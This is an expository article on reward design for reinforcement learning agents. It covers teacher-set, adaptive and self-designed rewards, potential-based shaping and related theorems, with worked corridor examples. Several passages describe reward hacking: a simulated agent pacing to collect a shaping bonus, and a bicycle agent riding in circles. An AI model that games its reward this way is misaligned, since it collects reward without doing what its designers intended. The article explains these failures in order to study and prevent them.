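# Reward design for reinforcement learning agents: rewards set by a teacher, rewards adapted to the learner, and rewards the agent designs itself

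## What reward design is and who can do the designing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards rather than from examples of the right action. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and video games, move robots and run industrial control systems.

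An agent's numerical rewards come from a reward function, which someone has to write. The easiest option is to reward the agent only when it completes the task. This kind of reward is hard to get wrong, but an untrained agent may act for a very long time before it completes the task, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Reward design means replacing or supplementing such a function with one that helps the agent learn faster. The agent receives the designed reward during training, while the original reward still specifies the task and is used to evaluate the trained agent.

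Reward designers differ in what they know. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, develops one method for a teacher who fixes the reward in advance, one for a teacher who revises it as the learner changes, and one for an agent that designs its own reward.

### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability of each action. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and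 its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Three further quantities recur in every method of reward design. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage,

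$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is positive when action $a$ does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state at once. Anyone who knows the optimal action values can act optimally by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest one.

In a simple example, an agent starts in state 1 of a corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5. Its two actions, "left" and "right", each move it one state over, except that "left" in state 1 leaves it where it is. Taking "right" in state 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal policy is to go right in every state. Under this policy, the discounted return is 10 from state 5 and 9 from state 4, where the reward comes one step later. The return is multiplied by 0.9 again for each state further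 left.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal state value (the value of "right") | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Value of "left", then optimal play | 5.905 | 5.905 | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| Advantage of "left" | −0.656 | −1.385 | −1.539 | −1.71 | −1.9 |

The corridor is a simplified version of ROOM, a test environment in Devidze's thesis. ROOM is a seven-by-seven grid with walls that divide it into four rooms, and the agent has four actions. Like the corridor, ROOM gives a reward of 10 for the action "right" at the goal, which ends the episode. This is the only one of its 196 state-action combinations that gives a reward.

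### Two ways to learn, and why a sparse reward slows both

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after every step. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then, with a small probability $\epsilon$, a random one, so that it keeps exploring.

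Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and after an episode the algorithm shifts them to make each action taken more likely, in proportion to the return $G_t$ that followed it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is REINFORCE, the basic version. Actor–critic methods put an estimate of the advantage in place of $G_t$.

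A sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere, hurts both kinds of learner in two ways. First, it is hard to find. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all unsuccessful attempts have the same total reward, so the agent cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Until the agent finds a reward, a Q-learner whose table starts at zero keeps all its values at zero, and a REINFORCE learner multiplies its update by a return of zero, so its policy does not change.

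How long this lasts depends on the layout. In the corridor, an agent that picks its actions at random needs 30 steps on average to leave from state 1, while the direct route takes five. For a corridor of $n$ states the average is $n(n+1)$, so fifty states take 2,550 steps, which a computer can simulate in negligible time. If every "left" instead sends the agent back to state 1, the average becomes $2^{n+1}-2$, which is 62 steps for five states and about two quadrillion for fifty. Devidze cites the general result that, in the worst case, learning slows down exponentially with the length of the delay before the reward.

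Sparse rewards can be a problem even in small tasks. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a grid of 25 cells, only four of which affect the reward. The task is less trivial than the grid's size suggests, because the state also records the contents of every cell and whether the agent is carrying something. According to the paper, ordinary Q-learning with occasional random actions gets too little signal to find either route to a reward within a practical amount of training. The paper's remedy is a form of reward shaping, which adds a further signal to the original reward.

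The second problem is working out which of the agent's actions earned the reward once it has succeeded. The University of Wisconsin–Madison physics lecture *phys361 S25 lecture 19 reinforcement learning 2* (2025) gives the example of a board game in which a player may gain the decisive advantage thirty moves before winning. In the corridor, with a learning rate of 0.5, the first success raises the Q-learner's entry for "right" in state 5 from 0 to 5 and changes nothing else. A second run straight to the reward raises the entry for state 4 to 2.25. Each such run extends the learning back by one state, so the agent needs five of them before it has any reason to prefer "right" in state 1.

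REINFORCE credits every move on the path at once, including the mistakes. Suppose the agent goes right, left, and then right five times to reach the exit. Its mistaken second move receives a weight of 5.90 and its correct first move only 5.31, because the second move is closer to the reward. Such errors average out over many episodes, but until then the updates are noisy. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), a beginner's tutorial, describes this variance as a critical weakness of policy gradients in long episodes with sparse rewards.

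A better learning algorithm can make it easier to assign credit, but it can do much less to help an agent find reward in the first place, since no method of assigning credit helps an agent that has never received any reward. Changing the reward itself can help most with the problem of finding reward.

### The design loop

Devidze puts reward design into a general loop of two steps. Write $\bar R$ for the original reward, $\pi^T$ for a target policy (an optimal or nearly optimal one, towards which the designer steers) and $\pi^L_{k-1}$ for the learner's policy after the previous round. In round $k$ the designer chooses

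$$R_k = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; I\left(R \mid \bar R, \pi^T, \pi^L_{k-1}\right),$$

and the learner then trains on the result:

$$\pi^L_k = L\left(\pi^L_{k-1}, R_k\right).$$

$L$ is whatever learning algorithm the learner uses. $I$ is the informativeness criterion, a score for how much a candidate reward would help. $\mathcal{R}$ is the constraint set, the rewards the designer is willing to consider. It might exclude any reward with an entry larger than 10, non-zero entries in more than a handful of states, or an optimal policy that fails at the original task. After the last round, the loop returns the learner's policy, which is evaluated using $\bar R$ alone.

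The formula separates two decisions that people tend to make together when they write a reward by hand: which rewards are acceptable, and which of those is best. The hard part is choosing $I$, because everything depends on it and the loop does not supply it. The thesis's three methods choose $I$ in different ways and run the loop with different knowledge.

In ExpRD (explicable reward design), the teacher knows the original reward, the optimal policies and their action values. It chooses the new reward by solving a maximisation problem once, before training starts. The criterion it maximises does not depend on the learner's policy, so every learner receives the same reward.

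**A teacher who adapts.** ExpAdaRD gives the teacher the same kind of knowledge and a view of the learner's current policy. The teacher solves the reward design problem again as training goes on, so learners that make different mistakes receive different rewards. Seeing the policy is harder when the learner is human, because the teacher would have to infer it from behaviour instead of reading it directly, as it can with a software agent.

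In ExploRS, the agent designs its own reward, with no teacher or target policy. It relies on the original rewards it has encountered and on its own exploration. It performs both steps of the loop itself, alternating between improving its policy and revising an intrinsic reward (one that it generates for itself), to which it adds a bonus for exploring.

In the first two methods, the teacher already has an optimal policy. If the learner is a software agent that can run that policy, the teacher could hand it over instead of designing rewards. Devidze justifies the methods by their applications. People who play educational games, practise on virtual-reality simulators or learn to program with visual blocks have to acquire the skill themselves, so a teacher can only arrange the incentives. Devidze also has in mind robots whose tasks are given as logical specifications or lists of subgoals, and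 defences against attackers who tamper with rewards. The experiments don't test these applications, since they all use simulated learners on small navigation tasks. Devidze also concedes that in several real domains nobody has an optimal policy of good quality, which is the reason for the third method.

A designer's knowledge can fall anywhere between full and none. A designer with only a rough idea of which states are promising may still use it in a technique made for experts. In that case, according to the thesis, the distinction between expert-driven and agent-driven design becomes less clear.

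### Invariance, interpretability, informativeness

Many different rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour, so a designer needs grounds for choosing among them. Devidze names three desirable properties.

Invariance means that any policy optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original one. A stronger version, which the classical technique of potential-based shaping achieves, requires the two rewards to have exactly the same optimal policies. ExpRD requires only the weaker version, so the designed reward can make some of the original optimal policies suboptimal. In a grid with many equally short routes, for example, the teacher can favour one of them.

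The corridor shows how easily a well-meant reward can break the property. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for "right" in state 2 to encourage progress. Going straight to the exit remains optimal. But if the bonus is 2, the agent does best to step from state 2 to state 3, go back, and collect the bonus again, forever. This pacing is worth 10.53 from state 2, while a direct walk to the exit is worth 9.29. Pacing becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 1.71, a threshold that few designers would guess and that changes with the discount factor and the size of the final reward. Loops like this are a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted.

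Interpretability is how easily a person can understand a reward function and diagnose its faults. No formula captures this, so the thesis uses proxies. ExpRD keeps the reward sparse by limiting the number of states in which any action has a non-zero reward. ExpAdaRD restricts the reward to a simple structure, such as one value per action for a whole block of cells, or a small decision tree. Sparseness is a useful but inexact proxy, because a reward of −1 for every step is easy to understand even though it is non-zero in every state.

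Informativeness is how much a reward function speeds the learner's progress. Measuring it directly would mean training a learner on each candidate and counting the episodes, which takes far too much computation when there are very many candidates. The designer instead needs a formula that predicts the speed-up and that an optimiser can maximise. ExpRD's formula measures how clearly the right action beats the wrong ones over various numbers of steps. ExpAdaRD's estimates how much the learner's current policy would improve after training on the reward. The two formulas can rank the same pair of rewards differently, so calling one reward "more informative" than another means little without naming the criterion.

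The properties conflict. The original sparse reward is invariant by definition and easy to read, but it helps the learner least. A larger bonus in the corridor gives a stronger signal, but one that is too large ruins the task. The most thorough guidance would mark the right action in every state, so that a learner need look only one step ahead. Nearly every state would then need its own value, and in ROOM the designer would face a table of up to 196 values instead of the original one. Devidze regards this last conflict, between informativeness and sparseness, as the key challenge, because for many tasks a highly informative reward has to be dense.

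The thesis rates six existing families of technique on the three properties. The ratings are the author's judgement and do not come from an experiment.

| Family of techniques | Invariant | Interpretable | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward (paid only on completion) | yes | yes | no |
| Hand-crafted rewards, e.g. for subgoals | no | yes | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | no | yes |
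| Optimisation-based techniques | yes | yes | no |
| Self-supervised techniques (the agent learns its own reward) | no | not applicable | yes |
| Structured rewards, e.g. logic-based | no | yes | no |

No family has all three properties, and the thesis's own methods aim to fill that gap. Devidze's text qualifies the table's yes-or-no entries. Potential-based shaping earns its "yes" for informativeness when the designer's potentials match the optimal state values, which means the designer has more or less solved the task already. With poor potentials, it may help very little. The "no" for optimisation-based techniques reflects uncertainty about their effect on the speed of learning. Researchers built many of these techniques to study attacks, in which someone alters a reward as little as possible to force a chosen policy on the agent. For structured rewards, the two "no" entries mean that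 the structure alone guarantees neither property, though a careful designer can still supply them.

The "yes" for self-supervised techniques needs the most qualification. Both methods the thesis discusses under that heading learn from non-zero original rewards and perform poorly when those rewards are extremely rare, which is when an agent most needs a better reward. ExploRS adds an exploration bonus to address this problem.

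## Changing the reward without changing the best policy

The standard example of reward shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). They trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to their account (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

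The five-state corridor has the same weakness. A large enough bonus for "right" in state 2 led to pacing, and so does a large enough bonus $b$ for every entry into state 3. An agent that starts in state 4 and alternates between left and right collects $b$ on every second move, for a discounted total of $b/(1-0.9^2) = b/0.19$. This exceeds the 9 for walking to the exit when $b$ is above 1.71, the same threshold as before. The threshold equals the value lost by stepping left once from state 4 (the advantage of "left" there is −1.71), because the bonus only has to make up for that step.

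Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced the failure with PPO, a widely used actor–critic method. Their agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. Each step that brought the agent closer to the goal earned a bonus, and steps away carried no penalty. None of the 20 agents trained on this reward learned the task. In episodes that ran out of time, the agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

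### Charging for every step back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. In the form they proposed, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the original reward:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent usually gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential, and it loses reward when it moves back down. In the corridor, a potential of 2.22 in state 3 and 0 everywhere else gives the agent a bonus of $0.9 \times 2.22 = 2$ for entering state 3 and a penalty of 2.22 for leaving. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces it to 2 and the loop adds nothing to the agent's return.

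Under the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the new reward $R + F$ has exactly the same optimal policies as $R$, whatever numbers the designer chose for $\Phi$. To prove it, add up the shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking does not change.

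The same sum, started from any state, gives the new values of any policy $\pi$:

$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. A policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is therefore just as close to optimal afterwards. A single step in a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, as the step into state 3 does, but an agent cannot raise its total by repeating the loop.

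Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. Roughly, a bonus that doesn't come from a potential favours one route over another with the same start and end. Someone can then construct an environment in which the favoured route is worse, but by less than the bonus. This result applies to a designer who wants a guarantee for all environments at once. It doesn't show that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, though Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that people sometimes read it that way.

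A designer who knows the environment can use some reward changes that are not potential-based without changing the best policy. One example is a bonus of 1 for choosing "right" in state 2 of the corridor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

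### What the designer has to know

The theorem holds for any potential, even a useless one, but Ng and colleagues singled out the optimal state value, $\Phi = V^*$, as an especially good choice. In the corridor the potentials are then 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. In state 3, "right" earns $0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$ and "left" earns $0.9 \times 7.29 - 8.1 = -1.539$. In state 5, "right" earns the original reward of 10 minus the potential of 10, which is also 0. Each action's shaped reward equals its advantage, which is 0 for correct actions and negative for wrong ones. This holds in general, because $R + \gamma V^*(s')$ is on average $Q^*(s,a)$, and subtracting $V^*(s)$ leaves $A^*(s,a)$.

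A Q-learner whose table starts at zero can now learn from a single step. With a learning rate of 0.5, trying "left" once in state 3 lowers that action's entry to −0.77, while the entry for "right" stays at 0. The agent needs at most one mistake per state before its table favours "right" everywhere. With the original reward, it needed five successful runs to reach the same point.

Computing this reward requires already knowing the solution, and the reward is harder to read. The corridor's original reward has one non-zero entry out of ten, while the shaped reward has five, one in each state.

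In practice designers estimate the value. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8, otherwise goes in a random direction, and costs 1. An agent that heads for the goal makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress per move, so they took the distance in rows and columns, divided it by 0.8 and put a minus sign in front. For a version in which the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they needed only the number of subgoals reached, $n$, and a guess $t$ at the length of the whole task:

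$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t.$$

After two flags the potential is $-0.5t$, meaning about half the task remains. Ng and colleagues noted that shaping can still be useful when the potential is very different from $V^*$.

Their grids had no walls. In a maze, an estimate based on straight-line distance can lead the agent the wrong way. To measure how much this matters, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. Each agent saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five square of cells around itself and trained for three million steps. The table gives the mean area under the success curve over ten runs, which is roughly the share of test episodes solved, averaged over training.

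| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With lava, the shortest-path potential helped a lot. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The unshaped agents failed mainly because they couldn't find the opening in the lava. With the larger view, 88% of their timed-out episodes ended before they had crossed the line of lava. The shortest path runs through that opening, but the straight line to the goal may not.

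Agents without shaping nearly always learned to cross the wall, so shaping could not help much. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower. The shortest-path potential had a lower average than no shaping, largely because three of its ten runs never learned, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so the theorem could not be used to predict which would help. The potential based on straight-line distance requires only the goal's position, but it did not help. The one that helped required the full map and the shortest-path distance from every cell, and those distances are already enough to find the route.

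### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed in 2003 what potential-based shaping does inside a Q-learner. Take two learners with the same experiences. The first receives the shaping reward. The second receives only the original reward, but each entry in its starting table is higher by $\Phi(s)$. When both process the same step, the error that the first learner corrects is

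$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and the error that the second corrects is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right].$$

The two are equal because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$ and can be taken outside the maximum. Both learners therefore make the same change, so the gap between their tables stays at $\Phi(s)$. The same argument applies at the next step.

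The gap in each state is the same for all actions, so both learners rank the actions identically. They behave the same way if they choose by that ranking, for example as Q-learners that usually take the top-ranked action and occasionally a random one. In the corridor, an unshaped learner could start with a value of 8.1 for both actions in state 3. After one step left, it would move its value for that action towards $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.561$, changing it by −0.77, the same change as with shaping.

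A Q-learner with a table could therefore get the same benefit from well-chosen starting values as from a fixed potential. Shaping remains useful with neural networks because their starting values are hard to set state by state. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers tables and does not extend without qualification to networks or to arbitrary learning rules.

In REINFORCE, which has no table, the potential has a different effect. If the episode ends with a potential of zero, the return after step $t$ changes from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state does not change the average update, because its effects on the probabilities of the different actions cancel out, but it can make the updates less noisy. For the agent that goes right, left, and then right five times, the original reward gave the mistaken second move a weight of 5.90 and the correct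 first move 5.31. With $\Phi = V^*$ the weights are −1.39 and −1.25, and the last five moves get 0. The mistake now becomes less likely, but so does the correct first move, because its return includes the effect of the mistake that followed. If a REINFORCE agent never reaches the reward, this shaping gives it no direction on average.

Actor–critic methods also learn a critic, which estimates state values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping leaves the learning signal unchanged if the critic's estimate is lower by exactly $\Phi(s)$. The potential can therefore affect learning only until the critic learns that offset, and it can help or hurt.

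A designer may want to recommend an action instead of a state. Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well, with

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a).$$

The learned action values then equal the original values minus $\Phi(s,a)$, which is no longer the same for every action in a state. Suppose the designer gives "right" in state 3 a potential of 2 and "left" a potential of 0. The original values are 8.1 and 6.561, so the learned values are 6.1 for "right" and 6.561 for "left". If the agent picks the action with the higher learned value, it goes left, even though the potential was meant to encourage it to go right. The agent must therefore add the potential back before it compares actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) also states this condition for such methods.

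### Potentials that change during training

A designer may learn something during training and want to revise the potentials. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives in the next:

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

The sum still collapses, now to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it arrived. Revising the potential between arrival and departure breaks this match. If state 4 has a potential of 5 when the agent enters and 9 when it leaves, the agent receives $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and loses 9 one step later, or 8.1 after discounting. Passing through the state gives it a net loss of 3.6. Learners that store old steps and train on them again have to watch for this mismatch.

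*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this theorem to keep improving potentials from a vision-language model throughout training. The equivalence with starting values no longer holds, because no single table of starting values can replace potentials that keep changing.

Bahrpeyma adds that when the potential comes from the learner itself, for example from its current value estimates, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged problem whose states include those estimates. The optimal policies of the original task may therefore change. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and hurt in others.

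Harutyunyan and colleagues went further in 2015 and proposed a way to turn any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential-based one. The method learns a potential that depends on state, action and time, and that satisfies

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

on average. Rearranged, this makes the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equal to the advice itself. There is reason for suspicion here, because a method that reproduced any bonus and always kept the best policy would make even the bicycle's bonus safe. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can in fact change the optimal policy. Their alternative is to add the advice openly and reduce it during training until nothing is left, so that the agent finishes on the original reward.

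### The end of an episode

In tasks that end, the proof requires final states to have a potential of zero, a condition that Grześ worked out in 2017. Shaping subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves that state, but the agent never leaves a final state, so any potential added there is never subtracted. Suppose the corridor had a second exit, so that "left" in state 1 ended the episode with no reward. If that exit had a potential of $x$, the agent would earn $0.9x$ more by leaving through it than it would with a potential of zero. The proper exit is worth 6.561 from state 1, so the wrong exit would be the better choice for any $x$ above 7.29.

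Setting the final potential to zero protects the best policy but can mislead an agent early in training. Designers often define the potential as minus the distance to the goal, which makes it negative everywhere else. Any step that ends the episode then raises the potential to zero and earns a reward, even if the agent has just died. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, a step into lava halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet.

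The death rates fit that explanation. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of training episodes without shaping ended in lava, compared with 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the rates were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. When training a physical robot, the extra failures could matter more than the time saved.

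Researchers disagree about what potential the final state should have when a time limit cuts an episode short. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) require a potential of zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential because the task has not ended, and accept a small error, which is at most about 4% of the largest potential with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps.

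### Scaling and shifting a potential

Multiplying all potentials by a constant, or adding the same number to each non-terminal one, does not change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko showed that either change can still determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time. They looked at the first update of a Q-learner whose Q-values all start at $Q_{\text{init}}$. That update raises a Q-value only if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, so the shaped reward should exceed this threshold for good actions and fall below it for bad ones.

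Even the ideal potential can fail the test. If the corridor's table starts at −10, the threshold is −1, and "left" in state 1 earns −0.656. The entry for "left" therefore rises, and the agent prefers it to an untried "right". Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learners with $\Phi = V^*$ on a 25-by-25 grid. Learners whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 improved quickly but took many more steps to settle, and starting at 0.01 removed that delay. The small positive value makes every untried action look slightly better than a known good one, so the agent tries each of them.

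The goal's own reward limits how far the potential can usefully be scaled up. Doubling the ideal potential in the corridor doubles the penalty for "left" in state 3 to −3.08. But it also raises the potential in state 5 to 20, so "right" earns $10 - 20 = -10$ there, while "left" earns −3.8. When the agent first reaches the goal, it therefore rates that move as worse than moving away. It eventually learns that "right" is better, since the long-run values are −10 for "right" and −11.9 for "left", but the shaping slows this learning. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with a value table that starts at zero, Müller and Kudenko's bounds require every potential to lie between 0 and 1.

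They recommend a shift instead. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for each ordinary step by exactly $b$. If each such step originally pays $r$, the choice

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

cancels the effect of both the starting values and the constant step reward. They tested this on a grid with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal paid a reward, the agents converged within 250,000 steps only if $b$ had the value from the formula.

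The results were less consistent when every step gave a reward of −1. Again only the recommended shift worked, but some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The shift makes the potentials strongly negative, so ending an episode in any way adds a large reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 and $b = 1$, this extra reward is 20. Because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, some agents learned to stay near where an earlier episode had run out of time.

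Two further tests used DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and ran training ten times for each setting. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of -1 for each step. The potential was the car's speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced agents that solved the task reliably. A shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, and the potential measured how upright the pole was. Shifts of zero or below sped up learning, while positive shifts left performance close to zero. The exact value mattered little in this task, where unshaped agents already learn well.

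Shaping rewards can also have the wrong sign when the potential changes only slightly, and no shift of the potentials can fix this. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that leaves a state with a potential of 5 must reach one above 5.56 to earn a positive shaping reward, so smaller improvements are penalized. Negative potentials instead reward small steps in the wrong direction. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially, which make small improvements larger, and they used these in all their main experiments.

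Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift to fix the runs that failed at the wall with the smaller view. Their shortest-path potential is −1 at the start and rises to 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.01 on every step. In the three failed runs, the agent collected between 2.51 and 2.77 in undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. Discounting removes this apparent gain over a full episode, but PPO learns from estimates over shorter stretches and from rewards that the software rescales.

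Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. If that reward had caused the failures, the shift should have ended them, but two of the ten new runs still never learned, while all ten runs without shaping learned. The average area under the success curve was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of the unshifted potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose this experiment after seeing the earlier results, and ten runs is a small sample. They suspect the failures come from either the rescaling or the difficulty of learning a critic that depends on the whole map from a five-by-five view, but tested neither.

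## Rewards fixed in advance by a teacher who knows the solution

Shaping with the optimal state values gives a learner its fastest start, but the resulting reward has a different value in nearly every state. A teacher who wants a reward that people can interpret has to set it to zero in most states and choose the remaining values well. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) introduced ExpRD for this purpose in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The teacher solves the task using a full model of the environment, then selects a few states and works out the reward for each action in them.

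### Comparing actions over a limited number of steps

ExpRD scores a reward by how soon the right action starts to look better than the wrong ones. Let $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that an agent collects on average in its next $h+1$ moves if it takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

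The $h$-step optimality gap of an action is the amount by which the policy's own action, $b = \pi(s)$, beats it over those moves:

$$\delta_h^\pi(s,a) = Q_h^\pi(s,b) - Q_h^\pi(s,a).$$

When $h=0$, only the immediate reward counts. When $h$ is unlimited, an action's gap under an optimal policy is the negative of its advantage.

In state 3 of the corridor, an agent that keeps going right collects the reward on its third move, so "right" has a value of 8.1 from $h=2$ onwards. An agent that goes left first needs five moves, so "left" has a value of 0 until $h=4$, when it rises to 6.561.

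| $h$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of "left", original reward | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 1.539 |
| Gap of "left", optimal-value shaping | 1.539 | 1.539 | 1.539 | 1.539 | 1.539 |

With the original reward, a learner that looks only one or two moves ahead cannot tell the two actions apart. With optimal-value shaping, "left" gives an immediate reward of −1.539 and every correct move afterwards gives 0, so looking further ahead does not change the comparison. Devidze proves that, in general, the gap under optimal-value shaping at every $h$ equals the full gap under the original reward, $\bar\delta^*_\infty(s,a)$.

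ExpRD uses this full gap as a standard for other rewards. The teacher picks a set $\mathcal{H}$ of horizons and adds up every shortfall:

$$I(R) = -\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\sum_{s}\;\sum_{a\ \text{wrong in}\ s} \max\left(0,\ \bar\delta^*_\infty(s,a) - \delta_h^\pi(s,a)\right).$$

This is a hinge criterion, so it penalises gaps that are too small but gives no extra credit for large ones. Under the original reward, state 3 of the corridor falls short by 1.539 at $h=0$ and again at $h=1$, which lowers the score by 3.08. The gap of 8.1 at $h=2$ counts no more than a gap of 1.539 would. Optimal-value shaping has no shortfalls and scores 0, the maximum.

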